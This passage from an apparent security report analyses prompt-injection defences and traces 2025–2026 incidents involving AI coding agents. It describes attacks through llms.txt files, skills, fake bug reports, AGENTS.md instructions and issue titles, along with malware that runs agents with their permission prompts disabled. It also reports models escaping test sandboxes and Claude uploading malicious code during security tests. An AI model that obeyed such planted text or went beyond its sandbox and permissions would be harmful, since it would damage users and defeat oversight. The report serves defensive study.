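Developers have responded by training models against adaptive attackers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training of this kind for a browser agent. OpenAI later trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, after which the model failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That is a large improvement, though it measures resistance to the attacker that helped train the model. For attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning, OpenAI says only that the success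 rate fell from over 95% on GPT-5.1 to below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found new threats to existing models by training the attacker further.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. It tested Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adjusted to the model's replies.

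The number of attempts can change a result completely. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the figure rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent chance $q = 0.178$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts would be

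$$1 - (1-q)^n ,$$

which reaches 79% after only eight attempts. It took up to 200 to get there in the test, and about a fifth of the cases never gave way. Some tasks must therefore be much easier to attack than others, and a company can't assume that the average applies to its own.

The invoice thief doesn't need any of these techniques, because a single edit to the record is enough no matter how many attacks the model has been trained to resist.

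### Limits on what the agent can do

Permission limits are meant to block harmful requests from the model at the action layer. Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies least privilege to individual tool calls. A policy specifies which tools and arguments are allowed, and ordinary code checks each call against it. In the original tests on AgentDojo, Progent reduced attack success from 41.2% to 2.2%.

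For the invoice agent, the policy might be

$$\text{allow } \text{pay}(r, a) \iff r \in R \;\wedge\; a \le L ,$$

where $r$ is the recipient's account, $a$ the amount, $R$ the set of permitted accounts and $L$ a limit. Whether this stops the theft depends on where $R$ comes from. If the software fills $R$ from the supplier records, the thief's edit has already added the false account. If $R$ is a separate list of accounts that someone has confirmed with suppliers, the payment fails. Progent can also have a model write and update policies as the agent works, which saves effort but gives poisoned data another possible way to influence the rules.

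Mandatory access control, which SELinux provides on many Linux servers, is stricter because a central administrator sets rules that neither users nor their programs can relax. A company could use the same principle to stop an agent from reading payment passwords, even if an ordinary user tried to share them. But in the invoice example, the purchasing clerk has the excessive permission rather than the agent. A rule that no single login may change a supplier's bank details would stop the attack at its first stage, before the agent was involved.

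A sandbox restricts the files, programs and network addresses that an agent can reach. It suits coding agents well, because they usually need only one project folder and a few websites. It also lets the agent interrupt the user less often. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

Sandboxes can have gaps. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes cases from July 2026 or earlier in which Claude reached the internet during security tests and gained access to three organisations' real systems. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. These models were working on hacking tasks, so they were much more likely than an invoice agent to look for a way out. Even a perfect sandbox would let the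 invoice payment through, since sending money to outside accounts is the agent's job.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, limits combinations of abilities. Without supervision, an agent should have at most two of the following in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three abilities should have a human or another reliable check approve its actions. The rule is easy to apply before anyone writes code, and it doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks. But an agent with only two of the abilities can still be dangerous. For example, one that reads strangers' messages and can change records could do damage without seeing any private data.

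The invoice agent has two of the three abilities, since it can access sensitive systems and send money. The rule requires someone to check its payments only if the company considers its supplier records untrustworthy, because reading them then counts as the third ability. If the company trusts the records, the rule wrongly allows the agent to run unsupervised, and the agent pays the thief.

Fixed workflows limit the order of an agent's steps. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six such designs. In the simplest, the model matches a request to one action on a fixed list and never receives the result, so text in the result cannot affect it. In another, the model sets its list of steps before it reads any untrusted data. CaMeL uses a more elaborate version of this design. These designs make an agent somewhat less flexible,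 but their protection doesn't depend on detecting an attack.

A fixed workflow of "look up the account, then pay it" would reliably pay the thief unless it included the confirmation step described earlier. The workflow's designer has to know in advance that a changed bank account is risky and work out the equivalent risk for every other kind of record.

### Human approval

Many agents ask the user before they run a command or make a payment. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of its permission prompts. In another Anthropic study that year, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%.

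A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. To measure attention, researchers would have to include harmful requests and count how many people caught them. Older research on security prompts gives reason to doubt that people pay close attention. In a 2012 study of Android phones, Felt and colleagues found that 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions an app requested during installation. Only 3% of those surveyed correctly answered all the questions about what the permissions meant.

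The design of a warning also matters. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt found that Chrome users ignored about 70% of warnings about invalid website certificates, while Firefox users ignored about a third. Differences between the users may explain part of the gap, but the Firefox warning also took more clicks to dismiss.

Some products replace many approval prompts with an automatic check. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides which actions to allow. SnipVote's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), a summary of a post by Simon Willison, describes an attack that reportedly got past this check 80% of the time. The attack used a zip archive containing a file with the same name as one of Python's standard components, so Python loaded the attacker's code instead. The summary recommends running such agents in a container or virtual machine with restricted network access and no passwords or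 keys within reach.

Approvers also depend on what the agent shows them. Truong-Le and colleagues note that an agent may give a misleading reason for an action, or spread a dangerous change over several steps that each look harmless. Ordinary code should therefore generate the approval message from the actual tool call, not from the agent's summary.

The message "Pay £8,400 to this supplier for an approved invoice?" would not help an approver notice the false account, because the supplier, invoice and amount are all correct. A better message would show the old and new account numbers, when the account changed and who changed it, with a request to call the supplier on a number from an earlier contract. The approver must be someone other than the purchasing clerk, because a thief with the clerk's password could approve the change too. If the company shows this message only when an account changes,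 the approver sees about eight a month instead of 1,000, and has time to make the calls.

### Defences that fail together

Companies often combine several defences in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose a hardened model resists 98% of injected instructions and a detector catches 90% of the rest. Then only

$$0.02 \times 0.10 = 0.002,$$

or 0.2%, get through. The second figure has to be measured on attacks that fooled the model, because a persuasive attack may fool both.

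Both controls fail every time when the account number is false, so their combined failure rate is $1 \times 1 = 1$. If the company also phones suppliers about changed accounts, and the call fails to expose 5% of thefts, 5% get through. Adding more defences against injected instructions does not change that figure.

Chu states a general version of this point as a theorem. Chu divides an agent system into seven layers, such as the model, its memory and its tools, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. This follows almost directly from how Chu defines the layers, and many real attacks cross several layers, which gives defenders more than one chance to detect them. The theorem is still useful because it shows why defenders should consider what each defence can observe, not just how many defences they have. Chu also sorted published work by layer and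 by how long an attack takes to unfold. Of the 28 combinations, seven had no published defence, and researchers had already documented attacks in three of them.

### Recovery after a harmful action

Recovery begins with finding out what the attacker changed. Suppose the invoice company learns in June that a supplier's account number has been wrong since April. It should stop the agent's payments and check every record the clerk's login changed in that period, because the thief may have edited more than one. It then has to find the copies. Let $A_0$ be the set of records the thief changed. Each round adds whatever an agent or person wrote after reading something already in the set:

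$$A_{n+1} = A_n \cup \{\, y : \text{the writer of } y \text{ had read some } x \in A_n \,\}.$$

The search ends when a round adds nothing new. In this example, the first round would find the agent's ledger notes, and the second might find a supplier report based on them. The final set will include many harmless items, since reading a false number doesn't mean using it. Somebody has to review the whole set, starting with the items that contain the thief's account number.

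This search requires a log of what each run read as well as what it wrote. Leong points out that some agent software doesn't record memory retrievals as tool calls, so an investigator who has only the tool-call log cannot tell which runs retrieved the poisoned memories. Existing monitoring standards allow software to record these retrievals as separate events, but a company has to turn this recording on before an attack.

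The company has to correct the source record before it cleans up the copies. If it deletes the agent's false memories first, the agent may read the uncorrected record and save the same error again. Restoring the whole database from an April backup would remove the false number, but it would also erase two months of legitimate changes. If the database keeps a history of each field's old values, the company can reverse only the thief's edits.

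The company also has to remove the attacker's access. Changing the clerk's password may not be enough, because sessions that are already open, and keys created during them, can remain valid. If the attack ran code on the agent's machine, the company should replace every password and key the agent could reach, since the attacker may have taken some that don't appear in the log.

Some effects are easier to undo than others. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, but it can't take back a leaked document that a stranger has read. Banks can sometimes freeze a stolen transfer if they act quickly. In 2023, the FBI team that works with banks to freeze stolen transfers acted on 3,008 incidents and secured holds on about $538 million of the $758 million involved. Those figures cover only cases that victims reported in time for the team to act. By June, the invoice thief would have had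 two months to move the April payment.

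## Scans and field experiments on deployed agents

Scans and field experiments measure how many sources an attacker could take over and whether agents in real companies would use them. Laboratory tests usually skip these steps and start with the poisoned data already in place. In August 2026, researchers reported that they had registered harmless packages under names found in software vendors' own instructions, and that coding agents inside large companies had installed them. The experiment shows that this route works, but not how often criminals use it.

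Scans measure exposure, not harm. Most of the researchers also work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to emphasize large numbers. For both reasons, it matters what each number measures.

### Unregistered names in vendors' instructions

Many websites publish a file called llms.txt, which summarises the site for AI systems. A software company's file often includes installation steps, such as a command to install a package by name. The command downloads whatever is registered under that name in a public registry, where anyone can register an unclaimed name.

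Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, collected these files from 6,214 web domains. The domains belonged to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms, according to the account quoted in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026). In 120 of the files, each on a different site, the researchers found at least one unregistered package or domain name.

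Published accounts of the study differ on the total number of files. Schneier's gives 8,265. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認*, gives 8,565, as does Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code*. One total is probably a misprint, but about one file in 70 had an unregistered name either way. The last two accounts also mention 237 references to unregistered names. These were spread across 120 files, an average of about two per affected file.

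The experiment had five steps:

1. A vendor's file tells readers to install a package that is not in the registry.
2. The researchers register the name and upload a harmless package that contacts their server when it runs.
3. Somebody gives a coding agent a task that involves the vendor's product.
4. The agent finds the instructions and runs the installation command.
5. The registry supplies the researchers' package, which runs with the permissions the agent already has.

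The first signal arrived after four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company. A signal from a second such company followed within the hour, and a few dozen more came later from large companies and startups. The package also recorded which programs had started each installation, which showed that Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, were involved. The researchers took no data and have not named the companies.

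They also tested five model set-ups with two command-line agents. 三村 reports that some agents, given only a vendor's name, looked up the official documentation themselves and installed the unregistered package. "Agents treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them," Hertz said in an interview that Schneier quotes.

The instructions in these files were honest when written, and nobody had poisoned them since. Some of the packages they named had later moved or closed, some did not exist yet, and some names contained typing errors. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* also lists copying mistakes and documentation that an AI had made up as causes. The attacker registers the name afterwards and never has to touch the vendor's website.

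Several of the controls discussed earlier would therefore miss it. The installation command looks normal, so a filter for malicious instructions would allow it. The file would also pass signature and hash checks, because the vendor wrote it and nobody has changed it. A company could reduce the risk by installing only packages it has already reviewed, or by not allowing the agent to install anything new. The vendor could also register every name it publishes.

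The same thing could happen to the invoice company's confirmation calls. If a supplier gives up its phone number and a thief acquires it, the company's contact list stays the same, but its confirmation calls now reach the thief.

An attacker had already used the method against Clerk, a service that handles logins for other companies' software. Clerk's documentation for agents contained a command that agents could run through npx, a program that downloads a JavaScript package from the public npm registry if it isn't already on the user's machine. The attacker had registered a package under the command's name, with code that sent information about the machine to an outside server. Clerk has since changed the instructions to specify its own package. The reports don't include the number of victims.

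Files written for agents also go out of date in other ways. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, found 32 llms.txt files that listed its crawler as not allowed. It was able to check robots.txt, the file sites actually use to set crawler access, for 31 of the sites, and none blocked the crawler there (*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026). The mistake is harmless, but it suggests that few people compare these files with what they describe.

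### How often agents read the files

Ahrefs' *97% of llms.txt Files Never Get Read (137,000 Sites Analyzed)* (2026) examined 137,210 domains that use the company's web analytics. About 38,000 of them had a valid llms.txt file, and 97% of those files received no requests in May 2026. Bots made 96% of the requests to the rest, but most of these bots were unrelated to AI. Many were checking websites for search-engine problems.

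This is good evidence that not every such file is dangerous, but it is weaker evidence about the files of software vendors, which contain the installation commands. Named AI tools made 19.5% of the requests, and Claude Code, a coding agent, ranked second among them. John Mueller of Google described the format to Ahrefs' sources as a temporary aid for coding tools that read developer documentation. The risk is therefore probably concentrated in a few files that coding agents read often.

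The Fortune 500 companies in the Pandex experiment were probably mainly reading other firms' llms.txt files. As of March 2026, only 37 of the 500 published one, according to PPC Land's *Only 7.4% of Fortune 500 have an llms.txt file, study finds*. A company can therefore be exposed this way even if it has never heard of the format.

The experiment leaves some doubt about which text led to each installation. The researchers' package could record that Codex had started an installation, but an agent might have found the same command in a vendor's ordinary documentation instead of llms.txt. In that case, llms.txt would matter less, but the problem would be larger, because correcting that file would leave the command in the vendor's other files.

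Some installations are also not made by agents. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes an incident from Anthropic's security tests in which Claude registered a package name it had found in a document and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen real systems downloaded the package in about an hour, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to inspect them. A count of downloads or signals can therefore overstate the number of agents deceived, unless the researchers also record what triggered each one, as the Pandex team did.

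### Package names that models invent

The model can also invent the unregistered name, as in the earlier package example. Security researchers call attacks that exploit such invented names slopsquatting.

The largest measurement of invented package names is in *We Have a Package for You!*, which Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples, which mentioned packages 2.23 million times. The package did not exist in 19.7% of those mentions. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. These models are now old, and current ones probably invent fewer names, particularly when they can search the web.

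Invented names are useful to an attacker only if they recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. An attacker could therefore find many of the names that recur reliably by asking a model ordinary questions that developers ask.

Documents can then spread an invented package name beyond the model that produced it. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* traces one such name, react-codeshift, which resembles the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Instructions to run it had spread through agent skills to 237 code repositories (the match with Pandex's 237 is a coincidence). Aikido's researcher registered the name before an attacker did and saw real attempts to download the package. By then, an agent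 could request it by following an ordinary-looking skill, without inventing the name itself.

The same problem affects web addresses. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes models that invent plausible web domains for a company's login page or programming interface. In what Unit 42 calls phantom squatting, an attacker could register such a domain and receive whatever an agent sends there, possibly including a password.

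Newer coding agents can look up a package before they install it. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* describes how Claude Code uses web searches and documentation to verify that a package exists. This catches nonexistent packages, but once an attacker registers the name, the package exists and the check succeeds. The agent also needs to check who published the package, when they published it, and whether the intended vendor recognises it.

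*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) describes how a manual check prevented an attack on the software firm Softjourn. A coding agent had recommended an invented package that an attacker had already registered and filled with malicious code. Softjourn requires staff to check every AI-recommended package by hand. The engineer saw that the code repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads, and stopped. This is only one case, and the rule would be harder to apply to an agent that installs dozens of packages a day without supervision.

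### Fake bug reports

Researchers at Tenet Security tested a more direct method and wrote the instruction themselves. Many companies collect software error reports through a service called Sentry, and developers now ask coding agents to read the reports and fix the errors. Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a fake report whose "Resolution" section contained an instruction to run a diagnostic package. Tenet had published the package and used it to confirm that the command had run.

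Tenet says that agents at more than 100 companies ran the test code in a period that ended on 17 June 2026. It also identified 2,388 organisations as exposed. These two counts don't give a success rate, because an exposed organisation might not use a coding agent, or its agent might never have opened a fake report.

The 100 companies are stronger evidence than the 2,388 because something happened on their machines. An attacker's package could have done anything the developer's account was allowed to do. But this is an ordinary indirect prompt injection, so the hardened models and filters described earlier might stop it. Those defenses have fewer signs of an attack to detect in the Pandex experiment, where the instruction really came from the vendor.

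Some of the most striking claims about exposure are not based on observed attacks. Tenet also says that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable to a technique that makes a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around its firewall, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. Such estimates tend to depend on how many companies use a certain product. They can help a security team decide what to inspect, but a company that uses the product may have settings that block the attack.

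### Malicious skills in public registries

Skills are easy to publish, and attackers began uploading malicious ones soon after public registries opened. In February 2026, the security company Koi reported on all 2,857 skills it had found on ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw, and judged 341 of them malicious. Snyk, another security vendor, published a study of 3,984 skills the same month. Two academic papers from early 2026, *Agent Skills in the Wild* and *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild*, covered larger collections.

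| Study | Skills examined | What the study counted | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | Skills judged malicious | 11.9 |
| Snyk | 3,984 | Malicious payloads confirmed by a person | 1.9 |
| *Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* | 98,380 | Skills confirmed as malicious by their behaviour | 0.16 |
| *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Skills with at least one security weakness | 26.1 |

The highest and lowest shares differ by a factor of more than 150, mostly because the studies counted different things. A weakness may be accidental, such as a script that requests more access than it needs, so the 26.1% figure doesn't measure the share of skills that attack their users.

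Counts of malicious skills depend heavily on a few prolific attackers. Koi traced 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to a single campaign, which told users to install a password stealer disguised as a prerequisite. Without that campaign, the malicious share of skills on ClawHub would have been about 0.2%, close to the figure in the largest study. One person with a script can upload hundreds of near-identical skills in a day, and a registry can delete them just as quickly, so a percentage measured in February is a poor estimate for the same registry in December.

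A count of skills also gives a skill with no users the same weight as one with thousands. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many agents loaded each malicious skill and what those agents did next. Download counts help somewhat, but automated scanners and attackers can inflate them.

In a June 2026 experiment that examined reach more directly, a skill reached about 26,000 agents before the experimenters changed the remote instructions it relied on. Such a skill can contain little more than a web address and a request to follow the guidance there. A reviewer who reads the skill before installation sees only the guidance the address returns that day. The publisher can later replace that guidance without changing the skill, so the skill's hash still matches and there is no update to approve.

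The agent treats the remote text as part of an installed skill, but the text is as easy to change as any other web page. A company could refuse skills that load remote instructions, or keep its own reviewed copy of them.

One publisher could potentially influence 26,000 agents, but to control them it would need each agent to use the skill again, fetch the new text and follow it. In the laboratory tests of skills described earlier, whether agents followed the text depended greatly on the model and the software around it. Even a low success rate might be enough for an attacker, however, since 1% of 26,000 agents is 260.

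### Source controls in use

A control on sources protects a company only if somebody has applied it and the software enforces it, and almost nobody has applied one to llms.txt. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found 110 web-hosting companies publishing the file in June 2026. None had signed it or published a hash to check it against, and the format's specification provides for neither. Search-engine optimisation plugins had written 28 of the files automatically, so those companies may not know what their files contain.

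Agents affected by Plugin4Shell, a vulnerability from September 2026, let developers pin code to one commit (an exact saved state of a code repository) but did not verify that the code they received matched it. A company could have reviewed the right version, recorded the right hash and still run different code.

A pin that is never checked looks the same in a settings file as one that works, so a security team that audits its settings would miss the failure. To test the control, the team would have to offer the agent code that doesn't match the pin and see whether the agent refuses it. This test takes a few minutes and is probably worth repeating after each update to the agent's software.

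Controls on publishers can fail too. With trusted publishing, a project tells the npm registry which automated workflow may release its packages. The TanStack attacker got around this kind of protection by running code inside the approved workflow. A flaw in npm's trusted publishing itself became known in October 2026. Companies that install packages depend on the registry to apply such rules correctly and can do little to check that it does.

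Pins and publisher checks are still useful. Plugin4Shell was a fault in how agents applied a sound idea, and developers can correct it. But a company gets the guarantees described earlier only if its software implements the design correctly. In the invoice example, a rule that holds payments to changed accounts would fail in the same way if the payment software showed the rule in its settings but never ran it.

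### Injected instructions in real files and traffic

Malicious instructions seem to be rare in llms.txt files. Common Crawl searched 584,107 of them from its July 2026 crawl. It found 3,793 with mild attempts to steer a model, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotional instructions, such as telling a model never to mention competitors. Ten matched the patterns of a classic prompt injection.

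A researcher read all ten and found that six were false alarms. Two came from an engineer's blog that explained how language models work and quoted the control markers some models use. The other four were genuine injections, a rate of about seven per million (4 in 584,107). All four seemed to be jokes or demonstrations. One told the model to behave like a dog and fetch another file, and another was a security researcher's clearly labelled test.

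The search used fixed phrases, so it would have missed injections written in ordinary business language and the unregistered names in the Pandex study, which appeared in about 1.4% of files. Common Crawl calls its figures lower bounds. The samples differ too much for an exact comparison, since Pandex looked at large companies and Common Crawl at sites of every kind. Still, honest instructions that an attacker could exploit appear to be far more common in these files than openly hostile ones.

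The Common Crawl figures cover what websites publish, and the Ahrefs figures cover requests. Neither set measures how often agents read injected instructions while working. That frequency is important because one hostile page visited by thousands of agents would matter more than any number of pages that no agent opens.

In February 2026, Microsoft security researchers published one of the few counts from live traffic, based on links to AI assistants seen in email over 60 days. They found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant something in an assistant's memory. Many were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI" and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were promoting themselves, not stealing money. The count shows that people already poison memory for commercial reasons, but not what share of links or sessions is affected.

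The false-alarm problem described earlier gets worse at such low rates. A scanner that caught all four genuine injections in Common Crawl's collection but wrongly flagged one in a thousand harmless files would raise about 146 false alarms for each injection it caught.

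## Incidents from 2025 and 2026, traced from source to effect

Attackers have harmed companies and developers through agent software, but in most of the known cases ordinary malware caused the harm, rather than a model's decisions. In two of the eight incidents below, planted text steered an agent. In five others, the attacker put malicious code into software that people installed, though in two of these the code also passed instructions to an agent. The eighth, a theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, is harder to classify.

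### A stolen key and a backdoored Claude Code extension

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Developers add features to the editor by installing extensions, one of which connects it to Claude Code. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace served a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor's *Security notice*, published that day, describes the malware, and Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from 13 November, traces the attack back to its source:

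1. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it.
2. The attacker used the key to copy data from storage that Cursor shared with Fireworks. The data included traces of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025, which Cursor had permission to use for training models.
3. A few of the traces contained working credentials that nobody had removed.
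4. With these, the attacker got into some of the online services that Cursor used and found more data there, including old source code, customer support emails and credentials that users had sent to the support team.
5. A credential stolen from Cursor's internal data let the attacker write to the marketplace's cache, a store of ready copies from which it delivers extensions. The attacker put modified copies of the Claude Code extension there.
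6. Developers who installed or updated the extension between about 2:27 am and 1:35 pm Pacific time may have received a modified copy.

The developers had good reason to trust the extension, since it carried Anthropic's name and came from their editor's marketplace, but Anthropic had not published this copy. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that an Anthropic staff member said the company's official channels were unaffected. Open VSX, the public registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never contained the malware either.

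The extension sent the attacker details such as the computer's name and the user's Git email address. To open a permanent back door, it also added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, tried to turn on remote login, and installed scripts that tried to connect to the attacker's server about once a minute. Turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, so the attacker usually could not have logged in. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the scripts.

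Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users may have received the malware. Probably far fewer had a working back door. The earlier thefts affected different people, fewer than 0.01% of customers, whose credentials were exposed in the traces.

Cursor lists the discovery of the intrusion before the publication of the extension, which suggests the attacker continued while the company was responding. Cursor then removed the extension, took the marketplace offline and got a cloud provider to shut down the attacker's server. Cursor last saw the attacker on 1 November, when it blocked an attempt.

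The model had no part in the final step. The malicious code would have run the same way in an extension that changed the editor's colours. Only the earlier leak from the traces was specific to agents. As Foma (2026) argues, an agent that works on a company's systems has to see credentials, so any record of what it saw may contain them. Foma describes a similar leak in Hermes, whose export feature left out the obvious secret files but included error reports with login tokens in plain text. Cursor has since expanded its scanning for stored secrets. Removing credentials before saving a trace would be safer, because scanning finds them only after they are stored.

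Three other controls might have interrupted the attack. Cursor could have made Fireworks' key work only from Fireworks' own network, and it has since added such restrictions where it can. But Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that intruders reached Fireworks' development machines on 24 October, and a restricted key might still have worked from there. Cursor could also have used credentials that expire after a few hours, which might have helped because most of the traces dated from the year before. Comparing each cached extension with the copy in the Open VSX registry would have exposed the final step, because the registry never held the tampered files.

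That last check depends on a clean registry, and attackers had used Open VSX before. In an attack reported in July 2025, someone uploaded a fake extension for Solidity, a programming language used with cryptocurrencies. According to Flower's *How to not Loose $500k to a Malicious Cursor Extension*, it had a copied description and inflated download numbers, and it enabled a theft of $500,000. The registry's operator, the Eclipse Foundation, confirmed in *Open VSX security update, October 2025* (2025) that developers had accidentally leaked publishing tokens, which an attacker could use to alter genuine extensions. A hash comparison would have approved both the fake extension and any genuine extension altered this way.

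Fireworks had more than 10,000 customers, and the breach affected others besides Cursor. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how an attacker used the company's valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a system that Uber had built for Fireworks. Uber's alerts never went off. The breach also exposed chat transcripts from under 1% of Notion's workspaces, according to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). Fireworks told Notion on 2 November that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which at first appeared to contain only synthetic test data, and confirmed the full set on 8 November. As in SolarWinds, one upstream compromise reached several companies, though access and data spread here instead of a poisoned product.

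### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

Some coding agents look for a file called AGENTS.md in the folder where they start, and treat its contents as standing instructions. In a software project, the file might explain how to run the tests. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a malicious AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder.

According to *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026), the AGENTS.md file read like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end was an instruction, presented as routine setup, to install a package called function-color before starting on the user's task. The agent tried to install it, but Forever's security software blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran, so the incident caused no known harm.

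The block worked because function-color was already known to be malicious. The campaign behind it had previously gone unnoticed for about two years, when a list of known bad packages would not have helped. Without the block, the attack would probably have succeeded. When the researchers gave the same file to Codex on an isolated machine, it downloaded and ran the real package. In Forever's tests, Codex ran the attacker's command more than 90% of the time. The company also reproduced the attack on Claude Code.

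The researchers could not determine how the file got onto the customer's machine, as David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*. Forever's title blames attackers who plant such files from the web, and the researchers showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click. But the user might, for example, have unpacked the file from a downloaded archive. Forever also reports that about half of its customers run coding agents in Downloads, which measures how many are exposed, not how many have been attacked.

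Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows its instruction file is working as designed. That seems too pessimistic. The software around the model could ask for the user's approval before it first follows an instruction file and again whenever the file changes, much like the separate approval for each new hook discussed earlier. Users might approve a bad file out of habit, but they would at least know it was there. A company can also forbid agents from starting in the Downloads folder or installing packages that nobody has reviewed.

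### Cline's issue-sorting agent

An attack using planted text got further against Cline, an open-source coding agent. Cline's developers used a second agent, based on Claude, to sort issues (problem reports) filed on GitHub. Anyone could file an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands.

The security researcher Adnan Khan found that instructions in an issue's title could make this agent install a package of the attacker's choice. Code in the package could then plant files in a cache that Cline's release workflow also used, much as in the TanStack attack, and steal the credentials for publishing new versions. Khan described the method in *Clinejection* on 9 February 2026, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflow.

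On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Its only important change was a line that installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. About 4,000 people or automated systems downloaded it in the eight hours before Cline replaced it. According to Khan, someone else had found Khan's test of the attack and used it against Cline. Cline had tried to replace its exposed credentials after Khan's report, but the stolen token still worked.

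OpenClaw is legitimate software, so the known harm was an unwanted program with broad access to the victim's machine. The attacker could just as easily have installed a password stealer.

This case involves both an untrusted source, the issue title, and a trusted one, Cline's official release, which users had good reason to trust. Steering the agent through the issue title gave the attacker a way into that release. The simplest control would have been to prevent the sorting agent from running commands, since it only needed to read issues and attach labels. David C endorses a rule that leads to the same design, under which a model's privileges drop to those of the party whose text it reads.

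### Malware that gave orders to agents

In July 2025, an attacker used a poorly restricted access token to add code to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The extension had almost a million installations, and Amazon released the attacker's code in version 1.84.0 as a normal update. The code was meant to start Amazon's command-line agent with its approval prompts turned off and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

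Amazon said that a syntax error kept the code from running and that no customer lost anything. The attacker told the news site 404 Media that they wanted to expose weak security. None of Amazon's controls stopped the release. A token with narrower permissions would have kept the attacker out of the repository, and a review of the changes in each release should have revealed the plain-English instruction to wipe a computer.

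A similar attack succeeded the following month. Nx is a tool for building JavaScript projects, and its packages are downloaded millions of times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions using a token they had stolen through a flaw in one of the project's automated workflows. When a developer installed one of these versions, a script searched the machine for passwords, access tokens and cryptocurrency wallets.

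The script also looked for command-line agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with the option that skips permission prompts and asked it to list files likely to contain secrets. The script then uploaded what it had collected to public repositories under the victims' GitHub accounts. The malicious versions were available for about five hours. Wiz, a security company, found over a thousand valid GitHub tokens in the published data.

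The Nx attackers didn't need the agents, because their script already ran with the developer's permissions and could have searched the files itself. Using an agent saved them from writing search rules for every kind of computer, and it may have looked less suspicious to security software, because developers' agents read files all day. A company could have blocked the whole attack by preventing packages from running scripts during installation. Forbidding users to turn off their agents' permission prompts would have stopped only the part that used agents.

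### Ordinary malware in an agent's components

Microsoft Agent Framework is free software for building agents. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of its main Python package on PyPI, the public registry for Python. The first appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second at 21:08, and both were gone by about 21:30 (Read, 2026, *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised*, a Wiz report).

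Each version installed a small file that Python reads whenever it starts. The file launched a program that collected passwords and access keys and sent them to the attacker. Starting any Python program in the same environment was enough to trigger it. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) points out that a developer didn't need to run an agent or even use the framework. Attackers had used the same trick in March 2026 in LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to different AI models.

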